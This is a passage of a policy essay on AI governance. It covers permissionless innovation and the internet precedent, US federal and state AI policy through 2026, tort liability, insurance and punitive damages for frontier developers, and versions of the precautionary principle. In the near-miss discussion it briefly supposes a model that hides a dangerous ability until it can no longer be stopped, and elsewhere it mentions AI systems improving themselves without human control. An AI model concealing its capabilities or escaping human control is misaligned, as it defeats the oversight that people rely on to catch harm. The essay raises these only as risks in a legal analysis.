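- **Market size.** A website that opened in Ohio in 1998 could reach about 270 million people who mostly shared a language, a currency and a body of federal law. One that opened in Portugal had ten million before it needed translators and foreign lawyers.
- **Capital.** American venture capital funds and stock markets were much readier to finance young companies that had never made a profit.
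- **Public research and defence spending.** Cerf (2014), in *The Value of Investment by the U.S. Government Cannot Be Overstated*, told the Senate that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency sponsored the internet, which took ten years to get from conception to operation in 1983. The US Air Force helped pay for an earlier radio network that influenced the design, and the National Science Foundation connected universities.

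Although Cerf is the best-known champion of permissionless innovation, he testified that only the government can sustain research of this kind, because businesses can rarely invest for so long and venture capitalists want quicker returns. The government also controlled entry, which advocates seldom mention. Until the early 1990s, the National Science Foundation restricted commercial traffic on its network, which was then the main long-distance backbone of the American internet.

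Research funding can't be the whole explanation either. The World Wide Web came from CERN, a publicly funded European physics laboratory, yet the companies that made fortunes from it were mostly American. In Cerf's account, the web spread rapidly after a publicly funded centre at the University of Illinois released the Mosaic browser and a private company, Netscape, followed. Since Europe had both the invention and public money, something else must have held its companies back. Regulation may have contributed, along with access to capital and its divided market.

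Studies of a single change in the law give better evidence than rankings do. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) examined about four million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that the number of new ones fell by half. This supports the claim that legal burdens deter small experiments, but it does not show that lighter rules would have given Europe a company like Google. Some of the lost apps may also have depended on collecting data that their users wanted to keep private.

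The evidence suggests that free entry helped American companies exploit advantages they already had. Requiring licenses for websites would probably have stopped many of these companies, but Section 230 also applied in Mississippi, which did not develop an internet industry like California's. The internet precedent also applies better to applications built on existing models, which can cost as little as a website once did, than to frontier models.

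### The harms, and the missing liability

Critics say that the same policy let online companies grow too large to correct before anyone understood what they were doing. They cite lost privacy, market concentration, harassment and damage to teenagers' mental health. Facebook's platform, for example, extended permissionless innovation to outside developers. One app collected data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, mostly from people who had never used the app but whose friends had. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million users were affected. The Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion in 2019, several years after the app collected the data.

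Defenders reply that the fine shows existing law working, since the agency needed no new licensing power to impose it. They also doubt that earlier regulation would have helped. Moutii notes that Mark Zuckerberg asked for more internet regulation in 2020, and suspects that Facebook wanted rules that would cost its smaller competitors more than Facebook. Some of the alleged harms are also hard to attribute. Researchers still disagree about how much social media has contributed to teenagers' unhappiness, and a regulator in 2005 would have had even less evidence. This reply is weaker on privacy, because critics had warned about personal data collection since the 1990s.

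Section 230 limited compensation for online harms, so the internet was not a clean trial of "allow now, compensate later", although both sides tend to treat it as one. A toaster maker can start selling without a court's permission but has to pay if its toasters cause fires. An online service often didn't have to pay for harm that its users did to one another, even when it could have prevented it. In *Herrick v. Grindr*, for example, a man's former boyfriend used fake profiles on a dating app to send more than a thousand strangers to the man's home and workplace. The man complained to the company repeatedly. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected the company from most of his claims.

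Platforms' legal immunity makes the internet's record harder for either side to use as evidence. If platforms had paid for more of the damage, they might have grown more slowly, so some of their success may be due to immunity and not to free entry. Some of the harms may also have come from the lack of lawsuits, in which case licensing was not the only possible remedy. Online shops were always liable for their own frauds and broken contracts, so online retail was a closer test than social media of the full doctrine, which combines free entry with liability for harm.

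AI companies may not get the same protection, because Section 230 covers information that somebody else provided and a chatbot composes its own answers. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the provision, said in 2023 that they did not think it covered generative AI. If they are right, permission by default would expose AI developers to more lawsuits than early social networks such as Facebook faced, so they could not expect to grow under the same conditions. The greater exposure would also make for a fairer test of Thierer's doctrine.

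### From the internet to federal AI policy

The first Trump administration brought the doctrine into AI policy. In January 2020 it published ten principles for federal agencies, including a cost-benefit analysis before any AI regulation. In The Regulatory Review's *Will the White House's AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?*, Abigail Slater called them "a clear win" for permissionless innovation and thought that competition with China had helped bring about this outcome.

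President Biden moved somewhat in the other direction. His executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and safety test results, though they still needed no approval to release anything. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and three days later signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, which directed agencies to find and undo any action taken under Biden's order that hindered American dominance in AI.

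The administration's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. It recommended removing regulations that hindered AI, encouraging open-weight models and considering a state's AI laws when deciding whether to give it federal money. It also recommended that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models for national security risks. The center examined GPT-5.6 Sol a year later, so a deregulatory plan helped build the capacity for the June 2026 restrictions.

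Federal restraint does not produce permissionless innovation if the states regulate instead. Thierer told a House subcommittee in 2025 that American developers risked being squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state and local mandates. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state may in practice set the rule for the whole country. The usual remedy is preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

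Congress has so far refused to preempt state AI laws. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By November, Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). When that also failed, Trump signed an executive order in December 2025. The order can't repeal state laws, but it set up a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money.

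A more modest proposal came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who soon objected to the restrictions on Sol. Their draft would override state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

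Preemption is hard to reconcile with the argument from dispersed knowledge, because Hayek's reasoning seems to favour letting fifty states try different laws and learn from the results. Supporters can answer that this works only if each state bears the burdens of its own laws, whereas California's rules also affect customers in Texas. That is a good argument for a single federal standard, but a weaker one for overriding state laws without replacing them, which would make permissionless innovation the default without anyone having to defend it on the merits.

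### Thierer's case against government control

By the summer of 2026, Thierer was defending permissionless innovation against proposals that went much further than testing. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the government to own half of the large AI companies, and officials in the Trump administration had discussed taking shares in some of them. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives Thierer's four arguments against such plans.

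Two of the arguments apply the points about discovery and capture to government ownership, under which officials would choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and companies would compete for political approval. Thierer adds that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies. The third argument is that the United States leads in technology because of private investment, and would lose this advantage by copying the centralised methods of authoritarian rivals.

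The last argument, about speech, is the most specific to AI. People increasingly get information from AI models, so a government that owns part of an AI developer could influence what they read. Thierer points out that the administration had already used its special share in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He also accuses the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission of threatening broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. An administration willing to do these things might well pressure a company whose chatbot criticised the president.

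These arguments, like Hayek's case against central planning, need a further step before they apply to safety rules. The R Street Institute essay skips that step by treating licensing and "extensive review procedures" as part of nationalisation. Its main historical example shows that a government can give up economic control and keep its safety rules. The economist Alfred Kahn helped abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes, after concluding that the industry had captured it. But Congress left the Federal Aviation Administration in place, and new aircraft still needed its safety certificate before they could carry passengers. Thierer himself accepts "generally applicable regulations" as a better way to deal with concerns about AI.

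The administration was not persuaded, and in August it moved to take a 5 percent stake in OpenAI. Thierer called this "a troubling move" in the R Street Institute's *Statement on the Trump administration's proposed stake in OpenAI*. A government can reject new regulation and still gain a good deal of influence over what a company does by taking a stake in it.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, pause advanced AI development indefinitely and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Some violations would carry prison sentences of up to 20 years. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that a pause would shrink the profits that Sanders wanted to share with the public. Pausing development does conflict with sharing its profits,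 but someone who thinks the technology might be catastrophic could reasonably put safety ahead of revenue.

### After the November 2026 elections

In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. The November 2026 elections changed the situation in Congress more than the president's position. Democrats won majorities in both chambers and take control in January 2027. In exit polls cited by Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, more than half of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

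AI has since become an issue in the contest to lead the Senate Democrats. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, who is challenging Chuck Schumer, proposes mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks their products create. Evaluation would impose a duty before harm occurs, and liability would provide some of the compensation for harm that Section 230 took away on the internet. A letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026) to both candidates goes further on one activity, suggesting that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without human control.

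None of this can easily become law. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, but ending a filibuster takes 60 votes and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the threat of a veto could push the two sides towards a light-touch law. Thierer is less hopeful, and predicts in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that the new majority will spend its time on investigations and subpoenas, which need no presidential signature, and that states will keep passing their own AI laws.

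## Liability and other remedies after harm

Permissionless innovation relies mainly on the courts to deal with harm from new products. Suppose a medical chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose of a drug and the patient falls ill. To win a lawsuit, the patient has to prove that the chatbot caused the illness and, depending on the rule, that the company was careless or the product defective. If the patient wins, the company pays compensation, which helps the patient but comes too late to prevent the injury. Only the prospect of having to pay can prevent injuries. Other developers who hear about the case test their own chatbots' medical answers, because a week of testing costs less than losing a lawsuit.

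The 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* calls tort liability (the duty to pay for wrongful injury) America's current default for governing frontier AI. The most common form is negligence, which makes a company liable if it did not take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula in which a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. For example, a $1 million safety test that would remove a 1 in 100 chance of $500 million in damage prevents $5 million of expected harm, so skipping it is negligent under this formula.

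A developer can't escape liability by showing that its rivals skip the same test. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats had one, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo, and the court found a breach of duty. Kierans and colleagues infer that voluntary AI safety standards already have some legal force, because a court can use them to decide what was reasonable.

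Chisholm, in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*, argues that courts applying this body of law learn better than a regulator would, because thousands of judges deal with real disputes rather than hypothetical ones. One of the essay's examples is a Canadian tribunal's 2024 decision that Air Canada was negligent over a refund policy its chatbot had invented. That case was easy because the customer knew exactly what had caused the loss and the airline could afford a few hundred dollars.

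### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell explained when liability works better than regulation. It depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for all the harm, whether the victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than officials do, because each company can match its precautions to its own risks. A regulator who can't tell the companies apart has to set one standard for all of them, which will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability also tends to be cheaper to run, since courts act only when someone brings a case, while inspectors also visit companies that would never have hurt anyone. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed the injurer's assets, or when victims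 are unlikely to sue because the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. Shavell thought that practice broadly followed this pattern, with lawsuits governing ordinary accidents and direct rules governing serious hazards to health and the environment.

A frontier developer usually knows its own model better than any official does, which favours liability, but it may still misjudge the danger. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) includes an extension of the theory in which the regulator knows something about the risk that companies do not. A government might, for example, have secret intelligence about how foreign hackers use AI models. Companies that underestimate a risk take too little care even if the law would make them pay for all the harm they cause, and a developer that believes a catastrophe is impossible will spend nothing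 to avoid being sued over one.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell assumes that a company picks the level of spending on care, *x*, that minimises its own expected cost:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, *q* is the chance that the victims sue, *h* is the harm and *y* is the company's assets. The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because a company can't pay more than it has. The cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The company's cost equals society's only if a lawsuit is certain and the company can pay in full.

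Suppose a company worth $100 billion releases a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected payment is at most $1 billion, a hundredth of the expected harm. If victims have only an even chance of suing successfully, that maximum falls to $500 million. A $2 billion precaution that removed the danger would prevent expected harm worth fifty times its cost, yet the company would lose money by paying for it. Even a company worth $1 trillion would expect to pay at most $10 billion.

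Lawyers call an injurer who can't pay in full "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that such injurers take too little care and engage in too many risky activities. An electric utility with $100 million in assets, for instance, might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only $100 million.

People who run AI companies may have strong reasons besides liability to be careful, such as protecting their reputations and their own lives. But these reasons would exist without liability law, so they are not evidence that liability is enough.

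### Sacks's case for product liability

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology and was the White House AI czar until March, replied that they were free to do so without the government's help. Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability* quotes Sacks as telling them to "stop pretending you need a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability". Product liability is the branch of tort law that covers defective products.

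Sacks also rejected any exemption from antitrust or liability law in return for safety measures. He agreed with Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, that developers of unsafe models could face civil and even criminal cases, according to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report relaying Bloomberg.

Sacks is right that official approval can displace liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that the Food and Drug Administration's approval of a medical device blocked most state-law suits over the device's safety. But Congress can decide whether approval has this effect. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court let a patient sue over a drug's warning label that the same agency had approved, because Congress had not ruled out such suits. A law on AI could likewise require approval and leave victims free to sue. Marcus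 (2026) argues more generally, in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, that AI companies should be liable for the damage they cause, but that this is no argument against regulating them.

Sacks was open to some rules that apply before harm. According to 凤凰网科技, he called transparency and audit standards a good idea as long as the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. Such rules would also help plaintiffs, since Kierans and colleagues found that secrecy about testing and safety practices makes it hard to establish who is liable.

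The dispute over liability is largely about the size of the risk, because the judgment-proof problem is a serious gap in this position only if enormous damage is reasonably likely. Sacks doubts that it is, and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic". If the worst an AI model could do were $5 billion of damage, a company worth $100 billion could pay for it, and the case for relying on lawsuits would be much stronger.

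### The European Union's new directive

The European Union has made it easier to sue software companies. Its revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product from 9 December 2026, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. The directive covers AI systems and applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. Injured people don't have to prove the company was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury.

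Proving a defect in an AI model could be nearly impossible for an ordinary person, so the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. This shifts part of the burden of proof to the developer, but only after someone has been harmed.

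The directive has large gaps for frontier AI. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, a patient might have a claim, but the hospital could not claim for its lost income. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which may exclude some open-weight models. In most cases a company has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, which may be true of some of the most worrying risks of new models. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims who sue for negligence, but abandoned it in early 2025.

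### Strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants American law to impose strict liability on frontier developers, which would make them pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. Courts already impose it for activities they consider abnormally dangerous. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger.

Under strict liability, victims don't have to reconstruct what happened inside a secretive company. Strict liability also covers risks that remain after the company has taken every reasonable precaution. Suppose releasing a model would earn a developer $20 million but leave $30 million of expected harm that no affordable precaution could remove. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing and releases the model, although society loses an expected $10 million. Under strict liability, the developer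 expects to pay the $30 million and does not release it. Weil, in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, considers this a basic flaw in the Hand formula.

Liability can lead a developer to hold back a model that would do more good than harm, because the developer pays for all of the harm but doesn't collect all of the benefit. If the model would have saved hospitals $50 million without the developer being paid for those savings, holding it back was a mistaken restriction.

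American courts may be reluctant to adopt the rule for AI. They generally require an abnormally dangerous activity to be uncommon, and more than a billion people now use AI, although very few companies train frontier models. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that courts should drop this requirement, because it exempts common activities such as hunting and construction no matter how dangerous they are.

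Strict liability does not increase the amount a company can pay, and it can give a judgment-proof company a weaker reason to take care than negligence does. Suppose the $100 billion company could halve its 1 percent risk by spending $800 million. Under strict liability, this would lower its expected payment from $1 billion to $500 million, so the precaution would not be worth buying. Under negligence, the company would avoid liability altogether by taking reasonable care, saving the full $1 billion. Shavell derived this result in general form. It depends on the court being able to tell what reasonable care was, and under neither rule would the company have a financial reason to spend more than $1 billion.

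Victims must also show who caused the harm. If an engineered virus spreads and nobody can establish whether its makers used an AI model, it makes no difference whether the developer was careful. Open weights make tracing harder, since the developer has no record of what people do with their own copies.

### Compulsory insurance

A law could require developers to insure against the damage they might cause. Each developer would then pay for the risk in advance through its premiums, even if an accident would bankrupt it. Insurers might also charge developers with poor security more, or refuse to cover them.

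This works only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is. In Shavell's model, companies that have to buy full cover take the right amount of care if insurers can observe it. If insurers can't, companies take no care, because the insurer pays for everything and the premium stays the same. An insurer can check whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but finds it harder to judge how well the plant trains its operators. With AI, an insurer could probably verify that a developer had run a particular test, but might not notice that managers had ignored the result.

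Compulsory insurance can also exclude small companies that ought to be allowed to operate. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns of this drawback, which is worse if the law requires companies to hold large assets instead of buying insurance. A start-up may be able to pay for the harm it can expect to cause but not for the worst case.

The biggest limit on insuring frontier AI is how much insurers can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that they could feasibly cover about $20 billion. In the example, where the company causes $10 trillion in damage, a policy of that size would raise the money available to victims from $100 billion to $120 billion.

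The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the US nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to it. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes similar rules for AI, under which the developer alone would be strictly liable, up to a cap. It argues that a cap makes the risk insurable and changes little about what a company pays in practice, since bankruptcy limits that anyway. But Kierans and colleagues point out that capping liability does not limit the damage.

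*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on risk. The paper concedes that governments would also be unable to pay damages for harm that threatens humanity's survival. A premium could still discourage developers from taking such risks, because they would pay it before any harm occurred. But officials would have to estimate each model's danger in advance, a task that advocates of liability wanted to spare them.

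### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's other proposal, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, tries to make companies pay for catastrophes that have not happened. Weil believes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages, payments beyond the victim's loss, in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

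Suppose the $100 billion company releases a model with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster, by helping criminals shut down hospitals across the country. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company expects to pay only $1 million of it. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10 chance that criminals will use the model to shut down a single hospital, causing $20 million in harm, and that a court would then add $1 billion in punitive damages. A 10 percent chance of paying $1 billion adds $100 million to the company's expected costs, which equals the expected harm from the nationwide disaster.

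This approach works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. In this example the disaster would cost 100 times what the company is worth, so a near miss must be at least 100 times as likely as the disaster, or the punitive award will bankrupt the company. If the chance of disaster were 1 percent, as in the earlier example, a near miss would have to be certain.

Weil concedes that liability would probably not deter any disasters that came without warning. If a model hid a dangerous ability until it could no longer be stopped, there would be no earlier lawsuit. Companies might also learn to prevent near misses while leaving the larger danger in place. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts this problem and answers that the size of the award should depend heavily on whether preventing the small harm would also reduce the large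 one.

A jury would find that hard to judge, and it would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never occurred. If its estimate were ten times too high, the company would owe $10 billion instead of $1 billion. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* objects that such awards would send companies a noisy signal and might violate the constitutional right to due process. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's loss would be constitutional, and the award in the example is fifty times the loss.

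### Other penalties, and rules alongside lawsuits

Some remedies don't depend on what the company owns. Shavell notes that the threat of prison can deter people who have too little money to fear a lawsuit, though imprisonment is costly for society. The law can also make a parent company pay for its subsidiary. If the $100 billion developer belonged to a company with another $3 trillion, the expected payment in the first example would rise from $1 billion to $31 billion. Regulators can recall a dangerous product, but not copies of open weights. All of these remedies work only if someone can trace the harm and a government is able to act.

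Even people who worry about catastrophes disagree about how much of AI policy should rest on liability. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the main problem, which is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them.

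Shavell's model suggests that the best mix of lawsuits and safety standards for a given harm depends on how much of the damage companies would pay for. If they would pay for most of it, as is probably the case with bad medical advice from a chatbot, it is best to combine lawsuits with a fairly mild standard, since the threat of being sued leads the more dangerous companies to do more than the standard requires. If they would pay for only a tiny part, no company does more than the standard requires, and the threat of a lawsuit adds nothing. Regulators must then rely on the standard alone, even though they may know less about the risk than the companies do.

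## The precautionary principle and its versions

Lawsuits deter a company only from harm it could pay for. A government that fears larger harm must decide whether to act before it happens, and often before scientists agree that it could. The precautionary principle is the best-known guide to this decision, but scholars have counted more than twenty definitions, some of which conflict over what should be allowed.

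A version of the precautionary principle has up to three parts. The trigger is the kind of harm that calls for precaution and how plausible that harm has to be. The remedy is what the government should do in response. Many versions also say who has the burden of proof. Suppose biologists suspect, but cannot show, that a new AI model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. Under a mild version, the government may not use the lack of proof as an excuse for doing nothing. Under a strict version, the developer may not release the model until it has proved that nobody will ever use it this way.

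### Weak, strong and super-strong versions

The principle comes from West Germany, where officials in the 1970s built environmental policy on *Vorsorge*, a word for foresight or care. They could rarely trace acid rain or North Sea pollution to a particular factory, and they did not want to wait until they could before acting. The UN's World Charter for Nature brought the idea into international documents in 1982. Under the charter, activities should not proceed while their potential harmful effects "are not fully understood". That would rule out most new activities, but the charter was not binding.

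Governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro ten years later agreed on a milder rule, which is now the standard example of the weak version. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures. The declaration does not assign the burden of proof. In the virus example, the government could comply by requiring the developer to block dangerous questions, if that cost little compared with the danger.

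Under the weak version, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to delay protective measures, but the principle does not specify how much evidence is enough to justify them. A supporter of permissionless innovation could therefore accept the Rio Declaration's wording, as long as the compelling case that Thierer requires for a restriction does not require certainty.

The strong version dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), differs from Rio in three ways. It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not; it does not mention costs; and it places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public".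 The statement sets no standard of proof, although in their introduction the organisers tell proponents to vouch for the activity's "harmlessness".

Brent Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, gave the super-strong version in testimony to the US Senate in 2002. Under this version, when there is a risk of significant damage and scientific uncertainty about it, nobody may go ahead "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". No amount of testing can show that damage will not occur. If a model completes 3,000 independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 trials. More trials would lower that limit on the failure rate but never bring it to zero.

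| | Trigger | Remedy | Burden and standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak** (Rio, 1992) | Serious or irreversible damage, without full scientific certainty | Cost-effective measures | Not specified |
| **Strong** (Wingspread, 1998) | Any threat to health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established | Unspecified "precautionary measures" | On the proponent, with no stated standard |
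| **Super-strong** (Blackwelder, 2002) | A risk of significant damage whose nature or likelihood is uncertain | Stop the activity | On the proponent, who must show that the damage will not occur |

Critics often treat the strong version as if it were the super-strong one. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends a version that shifts the burden of proof to the company but applies only to serious threats. Regulation is the default, but the company can overcome that presumption. American drug approval already works this way, and it doesn't require drugs to be harmless. Sachs adds that a law could let the company meet its burden by proving that its product's benefits outweigh the costs.

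The best argument for shifting the burden of proof is that it gives companies a reason to study their own products. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical, and a manufacturer that did no tests gave the agency no evidence. Sachs reported that basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of chemicals in products such as toys and cookware. An AI developer has the same incentive not to look for dangerous abilities if only the government has to prove that they exist.

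### The European Commission's conditions

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) appeared during a trade dispute with the United States over the European Union's ban on hormone-treated beef, when the EU needed to show that precaution was more than a cover for protecting its farmers. It limits the principle to cases where officials have identified a possible danger and evaluated it scientifically as fully as they can, but still cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Officials do not need a scientific consensus, and should consider a minority view if the scientists who hold it are credible.

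Any measure they take must then meet several conditions:

- **Proportionality.** The measure should fit the level of protection that society has chosen, and should not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but often it is excessive.
- **Consistency.** It should resemble the measures already in force for comparable risks that scientists understand better.
- **Costs and benefits.** Officials should compare acting with not acting, in both the short and the long term. The comparison is wider than an economic one, and public health has more weight than money.
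- **Revision.** The measure stays in force while the science is incomplete and the risk seems too high, and officials must re-examine it as research continues.

The Commission also asked for equal treatment of comparable products and for a decision about who should produce the missing evidence. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, European consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. For other products, officials may shift the burden of proof to the producer, but only case by case. The Commission's version is therefore stricter than Rio's but much less strict than Wingspread's.

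These conditions would help with the virus example. To be consistent, the government would have to either restrict textbooks, search engines and laboratory suppliers that would help an amateur just as much, or explain what the AI model adds. Revision is harder to apply, because the Commission tied it to scientific progress rather than a date. A ban on training a certain kind of model would also stop much of the research on how such models behave, so researchers might never gather the evidence needed to lift the ban.

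### Risks on both sides

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the best-known objection to the strong version, which is that it gives no guidance because in the cases that matter every option creates a risk to health or the environment. If a regulator approves a new drug, the side effects may kill people, but if it refuses, the disease may kill them. A principle that forbids every threat of harm therefore forbids both decisions and any compromise between them. Similarly, restricting an AI model that could help an amateur make a virus might also delay a vaccine.

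Sunstein thinks people believe the principle guides them because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, assume nature is benign, and focus on how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. This last habit could lead people to worry too little about AI, since nobody can remember an AI catastrophe.

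The objection does not apply to the weak version. Sunstein agrees that regulators should not need certainty, and that even a low risk may justify action.

Sachs replies that the strong version is asymmetrical by design, because it puts the burden on a company that wants to sell something risky rather than on the government that restricts it. But under the Wingspread statement, government entities as well as companies must take a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors", so Sunstein's reading of it is fair. The asymmetry also avoids paralysis only by leaving out some risks. Sachs argues more persuasively that legislators can weigh those risks when they decide which products need approval.

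The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more general solution in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). Under his consistency test, a version of the principle may not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. Suppose the trigger is a scientifically plausible way of killing a million people. An AI model that could help design a virus might meet it. The principle could then recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, because nobody has described a plausible way for screening to cause that many deaths. A ban on all use of AI in biology might fail the test if it could leave the world without a vaccine in the next pandemic. The regulator would then have to choose another remedy or set a trigger that distinguishes between the two dangers.

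Steel's test also helps with another common complaint, that the principle is vague about the remedy. "Precautionary measures" against a dangerous AI model could mean anything from a warning label to a worldwide ban, and neither Rio nor Wingspread specifies which. Steel adds an efficiency test, under which regulators should choose the least costly precaution that is consistent and effective. Together, the two tests, which Steel calls proportionality, require regulators to name specific measures and compare them.

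People can still disagree about which dangers are plausible. Someone who thinks an American pause would let China build a more dangerous system first will say the pause fails the consistency test, while someone who finds that far-fetched will say it passes.

### Peterson's impossibility proof

The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that might end in catastrophe. He set out four conditions and proved that no decision rule can satisfy them all. The precautionary condition is that if two actions could lead to equally bad catastrophes, people should prefer the one less likely to do so. Another is that a sufficient fall in the chance of catastrophe can exactly offset a lower chance of some ordinary benefit. The other two are that people should rank their options consistently and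 should not prefer an action whose results are never better and sometimes worse.

The conflict is easiest to see between the first two conditions. Suppose a policy has a 10 in a million chance of causing a catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of making everyone richer. Reducing the chance of making everyone richer to 80 percent makes the policy worse. The balancing condition implies that some reduction in the chance of catastrophe, say to 7 in a million, would make the new policy exactly as good as the original. But the precautionary condition implies that the new policy is better than the original, because it is less likely to end in catastrophe, so the two conditions cannot both hold.

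Peterson's proof is valid, but its precautionary condition is extreme. It gives avoiding catastrophe absolute priority, so no economic gain, however large, could justify an extra one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe. The Rio signatories asked only for cost-effective measures, and the Commission asked officials to weigh costs and benefits. Neither rule implies Peterson's condition. Thomas Boyer-Kassem made a similar reply in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), and also questioned whether a lower chance of catastrophe and an ordinary benefit can always balance exactly. Peterson's proof still creates a serious problem for anyone who wants both absolute priority for safety and ordinary trade-offs.

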